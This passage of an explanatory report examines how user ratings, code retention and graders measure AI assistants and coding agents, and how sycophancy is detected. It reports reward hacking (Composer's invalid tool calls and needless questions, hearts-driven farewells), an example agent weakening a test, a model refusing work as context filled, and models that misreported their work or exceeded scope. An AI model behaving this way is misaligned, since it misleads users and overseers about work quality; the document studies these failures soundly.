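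HH was easier to catch because it flattered everyone, including people who dislike flattery, whereas Williams and colleagues' model would have given those people no reason to complain. Their result also suggests that user ratings are riskier to train on than annotators' judgements, because a product with memory may have a good deal of information about the user, while a model generally has none about the annotator who will judge its answer.

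Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round, up to 75% of the training data, barely changed the harmful behaviour in the first situation. It did lower the benchmark score to 0.06, which made the model look safer than it had before this training. The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking situation the trained model stopped claiming success and steered users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to flag. In other situations the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

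The simulated users were language models instructed to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and the experiment with 2% supports this, although it gave the model an unusually clear description of each user. In further tests with subtler cues and equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned similar behaviour but had somewhat more trouble telling the two kinds apart.

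### Meta's V12

V12, a version of Meta's role-play characters, is a less dramatic example of over-optimisation in a real product. Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured how often their reward models scored the new version's answer above the old one's. Successful versions won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on traffic from internal testing. In the A/B test, it reduced depth and barely changed breadth.

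The researchers concluded that V12 had moved outside the range where the reward model's scores were reliable. Their other results suggest that this range is small. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Those batches contained conversations with later versions, so each new version made the old reward model less useful.

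From then on Meta treated a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, along with any win rate above 65%, and aimed for about 60%. V13 to V15 kept to these limits and engagement rose again. The limits are based on one failure and a few successes, so there is little reason to rely on the exact figures. They also protect engagement rather than honesty. Meta noticed the problem with V12 because the reward model and the A/B test disagreed, whereas HH's thumbs reward and A/B test agreed.

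Correcting the reward doesn't always correct the model's behavior. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the earlier turns of the conversations it was training on. They now clean those turns as well. Before training the reward model, they also discard pairs of answers that differ greatly in length or number of emojis, so that it can't rely on either.

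### Hearts as one reward among three

Han and colleagues used predicted reactions directly as a reward for Meta AI, alongside other rewards, whereas Nie and colleagues use predicted clicks only to help pick training examples. One reward model estimated the chance that a user would give an answer a heart, a second scored helpfulness as paid annotators judged it, and a third penalised unsafe answers. Each had its own set of prompts, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting behaviour. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per arm.

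| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, although Han and colleagues say in their summary that both held up. The 9.7% lift is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may leave many hearts.

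Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained on hearts, the hearts model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. After training, its score still predicted hearts, but hearts had become a worse sign of satisfaction. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the version with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying "bye" in every message to a user who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

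These farewells were the easiest change to notice, but they explain little of the gain. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. If farewells had the same effect in the test, the extra farewells would account for about 7% of the 28% version's extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Removing the farewells would not undo the other changes the model learned because they earn hearts.

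Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and preferring a smaller one. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should allow a farewell when the user is leaving and prevent one when they aren't. That depends on the helpfulness model giving bad answers low scores, since the hearts model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. They also recommend using the hearts model's score to decide on releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety. They don't list a check for sycophancy, although the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

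## User signals from coding agents

User signals should be more informative about coding agents than about chat assistants, because users can run code, which makes it easier to check than advice. A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands, and then reports what it did. Users rarely follow every step. Most read the summary and try the result, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the agent did the work.

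### What products log

The table lists the main signals, with examples of dispositions that each could reveal or miss.

| Signal | What the log holds | Could reveal | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits | Whether the user kept or rejected a proposed change | Misreading the request | Unfinished work that looks complete |
| Surviving code | The share of the agent's code still in the project after a fixed time | Leaving work unfinished or broken | Weakening tests |
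| Dissatisfied follow-ups | Messages that complain, correct the agent or report an error | Misreading instructions, stopping early | Claiming success without checking, if nothing fails at once |
| Interruptions | The user stopping the agent midway | Misreading the task, visibly acting beyond the request | Acting beyond the request while the user is away |
| Session ratings | A score for the whole session or part of it | Poor communication, unfinished work | Anything absent from the summary and the visible result |

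Suppose a shop's software should take 10% off an order but takes 12%, and a user asks an agent to make the failing test pass. The agent changes the test to expect 12%, runs it and truthfully reports that all tests pass. The user accepts the edit and moves on to the next task, and the code is still there a week later. The log would look the same if the agent had corrected the calculation.

Unverified claims are also hard to detect, because an agent that says its code works without having run it will often be right. If the code works for nine users in ten, those nine see nothing wrong, and the tenth complains about the bug rather than the unverified claim. Users may even reward an agent for doing more than they asked, since they are pleased to get an extra feature that works. They are less likely to notice that the agent also upgraded a library or deleted a file.

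The number of tasks an agent finishes is a poor guide too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an external check. Most of the models also changed code that was already correct.

### Accepting code and keeping it

The accept rate, the share of suggestions that users accept, comes from autocomplete tools, which predate coding agents. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it tracks how much an assistant helps. In the study, 243 people, mostly students, had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks with one of seven models or with no assistant. People without an assistant took about 400 seconds per task. The table compares three groups of models. The accept rates come only from autocomplete,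 while the times also include people who used a chat version.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Time per task, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds more |

Participants accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b least often, although the model seems to have saved them nearly as much time as GPT-3.5 did. The time savings are uncertain, since only GPT-3.5's was statistically significant.

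Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the task completion times better than the accept rates do. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. The models are out of date and a minute is a short time, but the result is a reason to trust survival rates more than accept rates.

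Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trained its autocomplete model directly on acceptance. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

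so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming that both figures cover the same amount of use. The model mainly learned when not to suggest anything. Cursor wanted this, because bad suggestions distract people, but the accept rate alone would give the impression that the model had become much better at writing code.

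*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026) describes how Cursor tests its agent's harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions, context and tools. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to read users' replies and judge whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat a pasted stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) as a reliable sign of failure, and moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. The inference from a stack trace is sound, but the inference from moving on is weaker, because a user who believes the agent's false report of success also moves on.

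These signals probably reveal some dispositions. Heule and Katz describe a model that began refusing work as its context window (the text it can consider at once) filled up, saying the task seemed too big. Users would notice that and complain. Cursor reduced the behaviour by adjusting the model's instructions.

How much code survives also depends on things other than the model. In one of Cursor's A/B tests, both arms used the same model, but only one arm's agent could search a project's code by meaning as well as by matching text. Heule, Jia and Jain (2025), in *Improving agent with semantic search*, report that code retention (how much of the agent's code survived) was 0.3% higher with the extra search tool, and 2.6% higher in projects with at least 1,000 files. Dissatisfied follow-ups were 2.2% more common without it. Cursor, which sells the agent, published these figures without sample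 sizes or confidence intervals. If they are right, a better tool can raise the Keep Rate with no change to the model, so a difference between two agents can't be attributed to their models alone.

The Keep Rate also depends on the kind of project. An abandoned prototype keeps all of its code, while a team working on a busy product may rewrite good code within days. Random assignment balances such projects between the arms at the start, but if users then start more throwaway projects with one version, its Keep Rate could rise even though it doesn't write better code.

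### Training Cursor's agent on live responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its own coding model, on users' responses in real sessions. Developers normally train coding models in simulated environments, where it is easy to imitate the computer but hard to imitate the person directing the work. Cursor gives users the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

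In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits by the trained model were 2.28% more likely to persist, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues again give no confidence intervals or sample sizes. Response times also fell by 10.3%, and a faster agent may annoy people less even if its code is no better.

Composer twice found ways to improve its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

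The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking a question instead. A simplified reward, not Cursor's own, makes the incentive clear. Suppose that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2$$

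on average, so asking a question is better even if the request was perfectly clear. Cursor saw editing rates fall and changed the reward to stabilise them. Thumbs ratings discourage clarifying questions, as Meta found, whereas this reward encouraged them. Neither signal measured whether the question was necessary.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer intended) is a bigger risk with live users but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done complain, so each hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

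This condition may not hold, and the two cases don't show that users' complaints expose hacks. Cursor caught the overuse of questions through its own monitoring. An agent that learned to weaken tests would maintain its editing rate, make valid tool calls and probably leave users satisfied, so none of the published measures would reveal the problem. Cursor doesn't report that Composer did this.

The speed of feedback is also a limitation. Composer usually gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit, which helps catch code that crashes but is too early to reveal a fault that appears at the end of the month. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But those users will also see fewer of the steps that led to it.

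### Ratings of whole sessions

Some products ask users to rate the agent directly. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings collected on the web version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped, the interface asked the user to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people. About 5% of sessions received a rating, and the average was 4.07 stars.

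To use the unrated sessions too, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the project's repository. Their estimate of average satisfaction with a version is

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + \lambda\big(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\big),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the real ratings, each $\bar f$ is the average predicted rating in that group of sessions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the unrated sessions look worse than the rated ones, the estimate goes down.

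The best model's predictions correlated at only 0.29 with real ratings, so they can correct little of the bias that arises when satisfied and dissatisfied people are not equally likely to leave ratings. Chen and colleagues report that the method narrowed confidence intervals by almost 40%, but predictions this weak should narrow them by only about 4%. The model may have been fitted to some of the same ratings it then helped to estimate, in which case the intervals are too narrow.

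The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent. Users rated agents running GPT-5 7.8% lower than those running Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven coding benchmarks. The ratings gap was widest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5's ratings were 17.9% lower but its benchmark score was 19% higher. The paper gives the correlation between the rating differences and the benchmark differences as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the figures it lists give about +0.3. With only seven types of task, some with as few as 35 ratings, even the sign of the correlation is uncertain.

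Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks miss things that matter to users, which is plausible because most benchmarks involve a well-specified task and no user. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites industry reports and surveys in which incorrect code often holds developers back less than the difficulty of directing agents and checking their output. But Chen and colleagues did not test the code from the rated sessions, so a low rating could mean bad code, or good code from an agent that was tiresome to work with. They acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture the quality of the work.

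The list of possible faults included skipped tests and unrequested features, but the language model that labelled these faults read only the users' messages, so it could label skipped tests only if those messages gave some sign of them. The labels are better suited to misunderstandings, which users usually correct. For example, agents that didn't show users a plan were 12.8% more likely to misunderstand them.

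The number of messages users send is hard to interpret. Users sent 32% fewer messages to agents running GPT-5, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people had given up, but users might also send fewer messages because the agent got things right the first time. When users sent more messages to agents that showed a plan, the researchers took this as a sign of engagement. According to *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), Agent Arena, which compares agents in live sessions, avoids some of this confusion by separating users' confirmation that a task is done, their praise or complaints, and the effort they spend steering the agent.

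Raters can judge more of a coding agent's behavior if they see what it did. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark for unnecessary defensive work, gives developers a structured record of a completed run. The developers rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, say whether they would accept the output as it is, and mark each action they consider unnecessary. Ordinary users could do this too, but few would want to after every task.

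### How much time developers think they save

Users can also be wrong about whether an agent helped them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers provided 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

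Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Other signals from the same developers conflict. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, which is consistent with the slowdown. But they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so a company counting lines would have seen a gain. Becker and colleagues also report high retention on Cursor. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, so they may have had a good reason to keep using it even though they were wrong that it saved them time.

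The trial covered large projects that the developers knew well, and the tools have improved a great deal since, so it doesn't show that agents slow developers down today. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

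METR considers these results unreliable because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR believes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are too low. The 2025 result still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even after many hours of using it.

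In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can exaggerate the benefit because people take on minor tasks that AI makes quick. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

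METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures are still uncertain, even though they replace people's estimates with a model's, because the model had to guess how long the work would take without AI and nobody did it that way.

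### Faults that users haven't found

Code survival has clear advantages over thumbs ratings. It needs no click, so a company can measure it in nearly every session that produces code, and it depends on what happens after the conversation. Code has to run, and in many projects a colleague has to approve it. In the projects that Becker and colleagues studied, merged code rarely contained mistakes because the review standards were so high. They also found early evidence that agents working alone on such projects often got the main function right but left out documentation or important tests. A strict reviewer would send that work back, so an agent's habit of leaving work unfinished would lower its code's survival rate, but someone building an app alone has no such reviewer.

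The signal still misses faults that nobody finds. In an invented example, 10% of version A's changes contain a fault, and every fault breaks something users can see. Version B has visible faults in 5% of its changes and hidden faults, such as weakened tests, in another 10%. Users remove a change once they find a fault in it and keep everything else.

| Time after the edit | Visible faults found | Hidden faults found | Code kept, version A | Code kept, version B |
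|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 50% | 0% | 95% | 97.5% |
| One day | 90% | 5% | 91% | 95% |
| One month | 100% | 40% | 90% | 91% |

Version B has 50% more faults than version A, but more of its code survives at every time measured. Once users have found all the visible faults, B falls behind only if they also find more than half of the hidden ones. B's lead grows from 2.5 percentage points after an hour to 4 after a day, then shrinks to 1 after a month. A company that updates its model every five hours can't wait a month for results. Training on the early figures would favour agents whose faults are hard to see, much as training on approval in Wen and colleagues' experiment favoured wrong programs that passed evaluators' tests.

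Users find fewer hidden faults when they understand the code less well, and agents may reduce that understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built a web application with an agent that wrote the code for them and people who used a chatbot that made sure they wrote it themselves. The agent's users completed the first task more accurately. Participants preferred the agent even though its users did substantially worse on questions about their own code, and not much better when they had to extend it without the agent.

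Their preference was reasonable if they only wanted a working application. But the study gives a reason to expect signals from coding agents to become less informative as people delegate more. Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. They would probably have more trouble noticing a weakened test, but their accept rates and ratings might still be as high as anyone's.

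## Measuring a disposition inside a product test

To find out whether a new version is more sycophantic, a company can keep the random assignment of an A/B test and have graders label a sample of each version's responses. A grader is a person or model that checks each response for a defined behaviour, regardless of what the user thought of it.

### Defining, sampling and grading

"Sycophantic" is too vague for graders to apply consistently, so they need a more specific label, such as "drops a correct answer after an objection that contains no new argument." The company also has to state the range of prompts, because only some messages give the model a chance to behave this way. Suppose that 2% of users' messages are mistaken objections and the model gives way to 12% of them. The model then gives way in 0.24% of all its responses. That rate would double if users made these objections twice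 as often, even if the model stayed the same, but the rate among responses to the objections would still be 12%.

The company then draws responses at random from both arms, including the large majority that nobody rated. If it graded only rated responses, the result would depend on which users choose to rate. Drawing one response per user keeps a few heavy users from dominating the sample.

Graders shouldn't see the ratings or know which arm a response came from. A grader who sees a thumbs-up may judge a flattering answer more leniently, and the labels would then partly repeat the ratings. Users' later messages also reveal their reactions, so each transcript should end with the response being graded. The company should finalize the grader's instructions before it looks at any results. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting them until its preferred version came out ahead.

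### Correcting for the grader's errors

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of responses with the behaviour that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of responses without it that the grader leaves unflagged. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate}).$$

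Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 6% of responses from the new version and 4% from the old one. The true rates are 0.04/0.78 = 5.1% and 0.02/0.78 = 2.6%. The new version shows the behaviour twice as often as the old one but is flagged only 1.5 times as often, because false alarms add about 1.9 points to both flagged rates.

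The corrected ratio depends heavily on the specificity, which the company has to estimate. Suppose people check 500 responses that lack the behaviour and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. The estimate is 98%, but the 95% interval runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%, and over that range the ratio between the versions varies from 6 to 1.7. The difference between the versions stays at about 2.5 or 2.6 percentage points, so it is the safer figure to report. If the formula gives a negative rate, the grader is probably making fewer false alarms on these responses than it made in the check.

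A grader's sensitivity is harder to estimate when the behaviour is rare. If 3% of responses show it, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 30 examples. Adding examples that people wrote for the purpose gives a bigger sample, but if these are blatant, the grader will look better than it is.

The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates in both arms. Suppose the new version is more polite, and the grader sometimes mistakes politeness for sycophancy. Its specificity might then be 0.96 on the new version and 0.98 on the old one. In that case, the new version's 6% becomes 0.02/0.76 = 2.6%, the same as the old version's true rate. The company therefore needs people to check the grader separately in each arm.

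An overall agreement figure doesn't show how often a grader misses a behaviour or flags it wrongly. For a behaviour that occurs in 3% of responses, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with people 97% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with its grader for factual errors 75% of the time, and that when they disagreed, the grader tended to find real errors people had missed. That is some reassurance about the grader's sensitivity, but it doesn't give the rate of either kind of mistake.

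### Replaying the same prompts

The company can replay the same prompts through both models to remove the difference in prompts that builds up between the arms. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before a release. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. A grader with fixed instructions then labels the new responses. After the release, the same grader labels real traffic, so the researchers can check their predictions.

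In an A/B test, both models are already running, so the company can replay each arm's prompts through both. The table shows how often each version gives in, using the earlier example in which version B is firmer than version A but also warmer, so people bring it more personal problems.

| Source of the prompts | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users of version A | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Users of version B | 19.0% | 13.8% |

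The logs contain only the 12.0% and 13.8% rates. The other two come from replay, and B gives way less often on both sets of prompts. The company should also replay each version on its own users' prompts. If B's replayed rate is far from the 13.8% in the logs, the replay differs from the product in some way, such as the system prompt or a search tool.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models. Where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between two releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Replay's typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. But assuming that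 GPT-5.4's rates would equal GPT-5.2's worked about as well as replay overall, because many of the rates hardly changed.

Sycophancy was not one of the 20 categories. The table shows cases per 100,000 responses for the categories closest to it and for one clear success.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, predicted by replay | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
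| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted a rise in concealed uncertainty that did not occur, and missed a rise of about 150% in encouraging emotional reliance. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product. If the environment had matched perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would still have been a factor of about 2.5. Emotional reliance may also be hard to replay because it develops over many messages and the method regenerates only one. However, early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions.

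Replayed conversations cause two further problems in tests of sycophancy. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the new model may imitate their flattery, much as Meta's role-play models copied emojis from earlier turns. The user's objection also responds to the old model's answer, so the test may measure whether the new model defends a claim it would not have made. The company can let the new model answer first and then send the objection, but it has to discard the cases in which the objection no longer fits.

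Replay does have an advantage over prompts that researchers write, because a model is less likely to recognise it as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests.

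OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. To test the model that failed to object when a user planned to stop a prescribed medicine, the company would have to write the prompts itself. If it wrote 200, a model that objects 95% of the time would fail about 10 of them, and one that objects 40% of the time would fail about 120. These prompts would show what the model does in that situation, but traffic data are needed to estimate how often the situation arises.

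### Sycophancy in the GPT-5 tests

OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests of gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, using a random sample of responses. The share of sycophantic responses was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paid users than with the most recent GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the slower gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. The score for gpt-5-main was 64% lower than for GPT-4o, so a change in users' prompts probably doesn't explain most of the fall in the A/B tests.

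OpenAI calls the online figures preliminary and gives only relative changes. A fall of 69% could be from 10% to 3.1% of responses, or from 1% to 0.31%. The system card gives no error rates for the sycophancy grader. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, flagged rates of 10% and 3.1% would mean true rates of 10.3% and 1.4%, a fall of 86%. The baseline, GPT-4o, was still sycophantic after the April rollback, so a large improvement doesn't show that GPT-5's rate was low.

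OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, which makes the A/B test results harder to interpret. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that more subtle sycophancy is a large improvement in the short run, but warns that training against the visible kind teaches a model to flatter without people noticing. The system card doesn't rule this out, since OpenAI doesn't say in it whether the grader in the A/B tests differed from the one used in training. A grader that played no part in training would provide better evidence, particularly if it measured a different sign of sycophancy.

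That October, OpenAI measured a related behaviour, how its model responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. OpenAI judged the responses against its own description of a good response, which doesn't depend on whether the distressed person liked it.

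### Courtesy that counts as sycophancy

A grader can follow its instructions correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that common measures of sycophancy also respond to courteous disagreement. They used Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to the top-ranked comment. Their sycophancy score counted four features of a reply: validating the writer, being indirect, accepting the writer's framing, and sounding more positive than another reply to the same post. They also scored receptiveness, or language that shows willingness to engage with the other person's view, even when disagreeing with it. Among replies that told the writer they were in the wrong, the two scores correlated at 0.64.

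The researchers then had a model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially. If a new version of an assistant learned to disagree more politely, a grader using these features would score it as more sycophantic.

People generally preferred the polite versions. Isley and colleagues showed 200 participants pairs of replies with the same verdict, and participants rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Rewriting the models' replies, which were already more courteous, added only 0.13 points. Participants who thought the writer was in the wrong also preferred the rewritten versions. But participants were judging replies to strangers, so the result doesn't show how the writers would have reacted.

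The finding affects some of the evidence on sycophancy and ratings. Three of the four features come from ELEPHANT, the benchmark on which Naveed and Fain's baseline affirmed users far more often than their objective persona did. Courtesy may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain the baseline's lower accuracy under pressure.

Isley and colleagues also offer a measure of deference that ignores tone. They give a model the same conflict twice, once in the writer's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person. A model that blames the writer less when the writer is asking is deferring to them. A language model compares the two replies and assigns $R = 1$ if the third-person reply blames the writer more, $R = 0$ if it blames them less, and $R = \tfrac{1}{2}$ if the blame is equal. The score is the average over conflicts:

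$$\text{Syc} = E\big[R(\text{first-person reply},\ \text{third-person reply})\big].$$

A score of 0.5 means no deference on average. If the third-person reply assigns more blame in 20 conflicts out of 100, less in 8 and the same in 72, the score is (20 + 36)/100 = 0.56. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, scored 0.56. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

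The researchers then instructed two of these models to be more receptive. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54, so the instruction also produced some deference. When the models first reached a verdict and then revised the wording, they became much more receptive, but their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

A company could apply this comparison to a product test by having a model rewrite users' accounts in the third person and giving both versions to both assistants. The measure covers only one cue, which side of a conflict the user is on, and Isley and colleagues tested it only on moral advice. A model that excused everyone would also score 0.5, so the company would still need to check whether the verdicts are reasonable.

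Another tool, the Social Sycophancy Scale, measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Rehani and colleagues reduced 30 candidate statements to eight by testing them on 877 people. Raters mark how much they agree with each statement on a five-point scale. One statement is "Questioned A's assumptions", where A is the user, and agreeing with it lowers the score. In two samples, chatbots instructed to be highly sycophantic scored about 4.0 on average, while chatbots instructed to challenge the user scored 2.7 and 2.9.

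Rehani and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people did. This is only limited evidence that the models apply the scale well, because the chatbots were deliberately extreme and the models may not have told the three traits apart. People's excitement ratings differed by only about 0.4 points between the two kinds of chatbot, while the models' ratings differed by 1.9 to 2.2. A company that wanted to discourage grovelling but keep enthusiasm could not rely on those scores. Each model also rated each conversation only once, so nobody knows how stable its ratings are.

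The scale doesn't account for whether the user was right, so an assistant that agrees with a correct statement scores higher for uncritical agreement than one that disputes it. The scale is therefore better suited to comparing versions on the same prompts than to measuring how much of a version's agreement was wrong.

### Launch decisions in 2026

OpenAI has since used direct measurements to stop a release. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on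 staying within scope and describing its work to users.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was also less likely to give up when a task became hard. Users notice that improvement more readily than a false account of the work, so ratings might well have favoured the new model. The press reports mention no A/B test. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update that behaviour could block a release.

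A regression doesn't always prevent a release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card for two models that OpenAI did release. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 gives no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how large a regression has to be to stop a launch.

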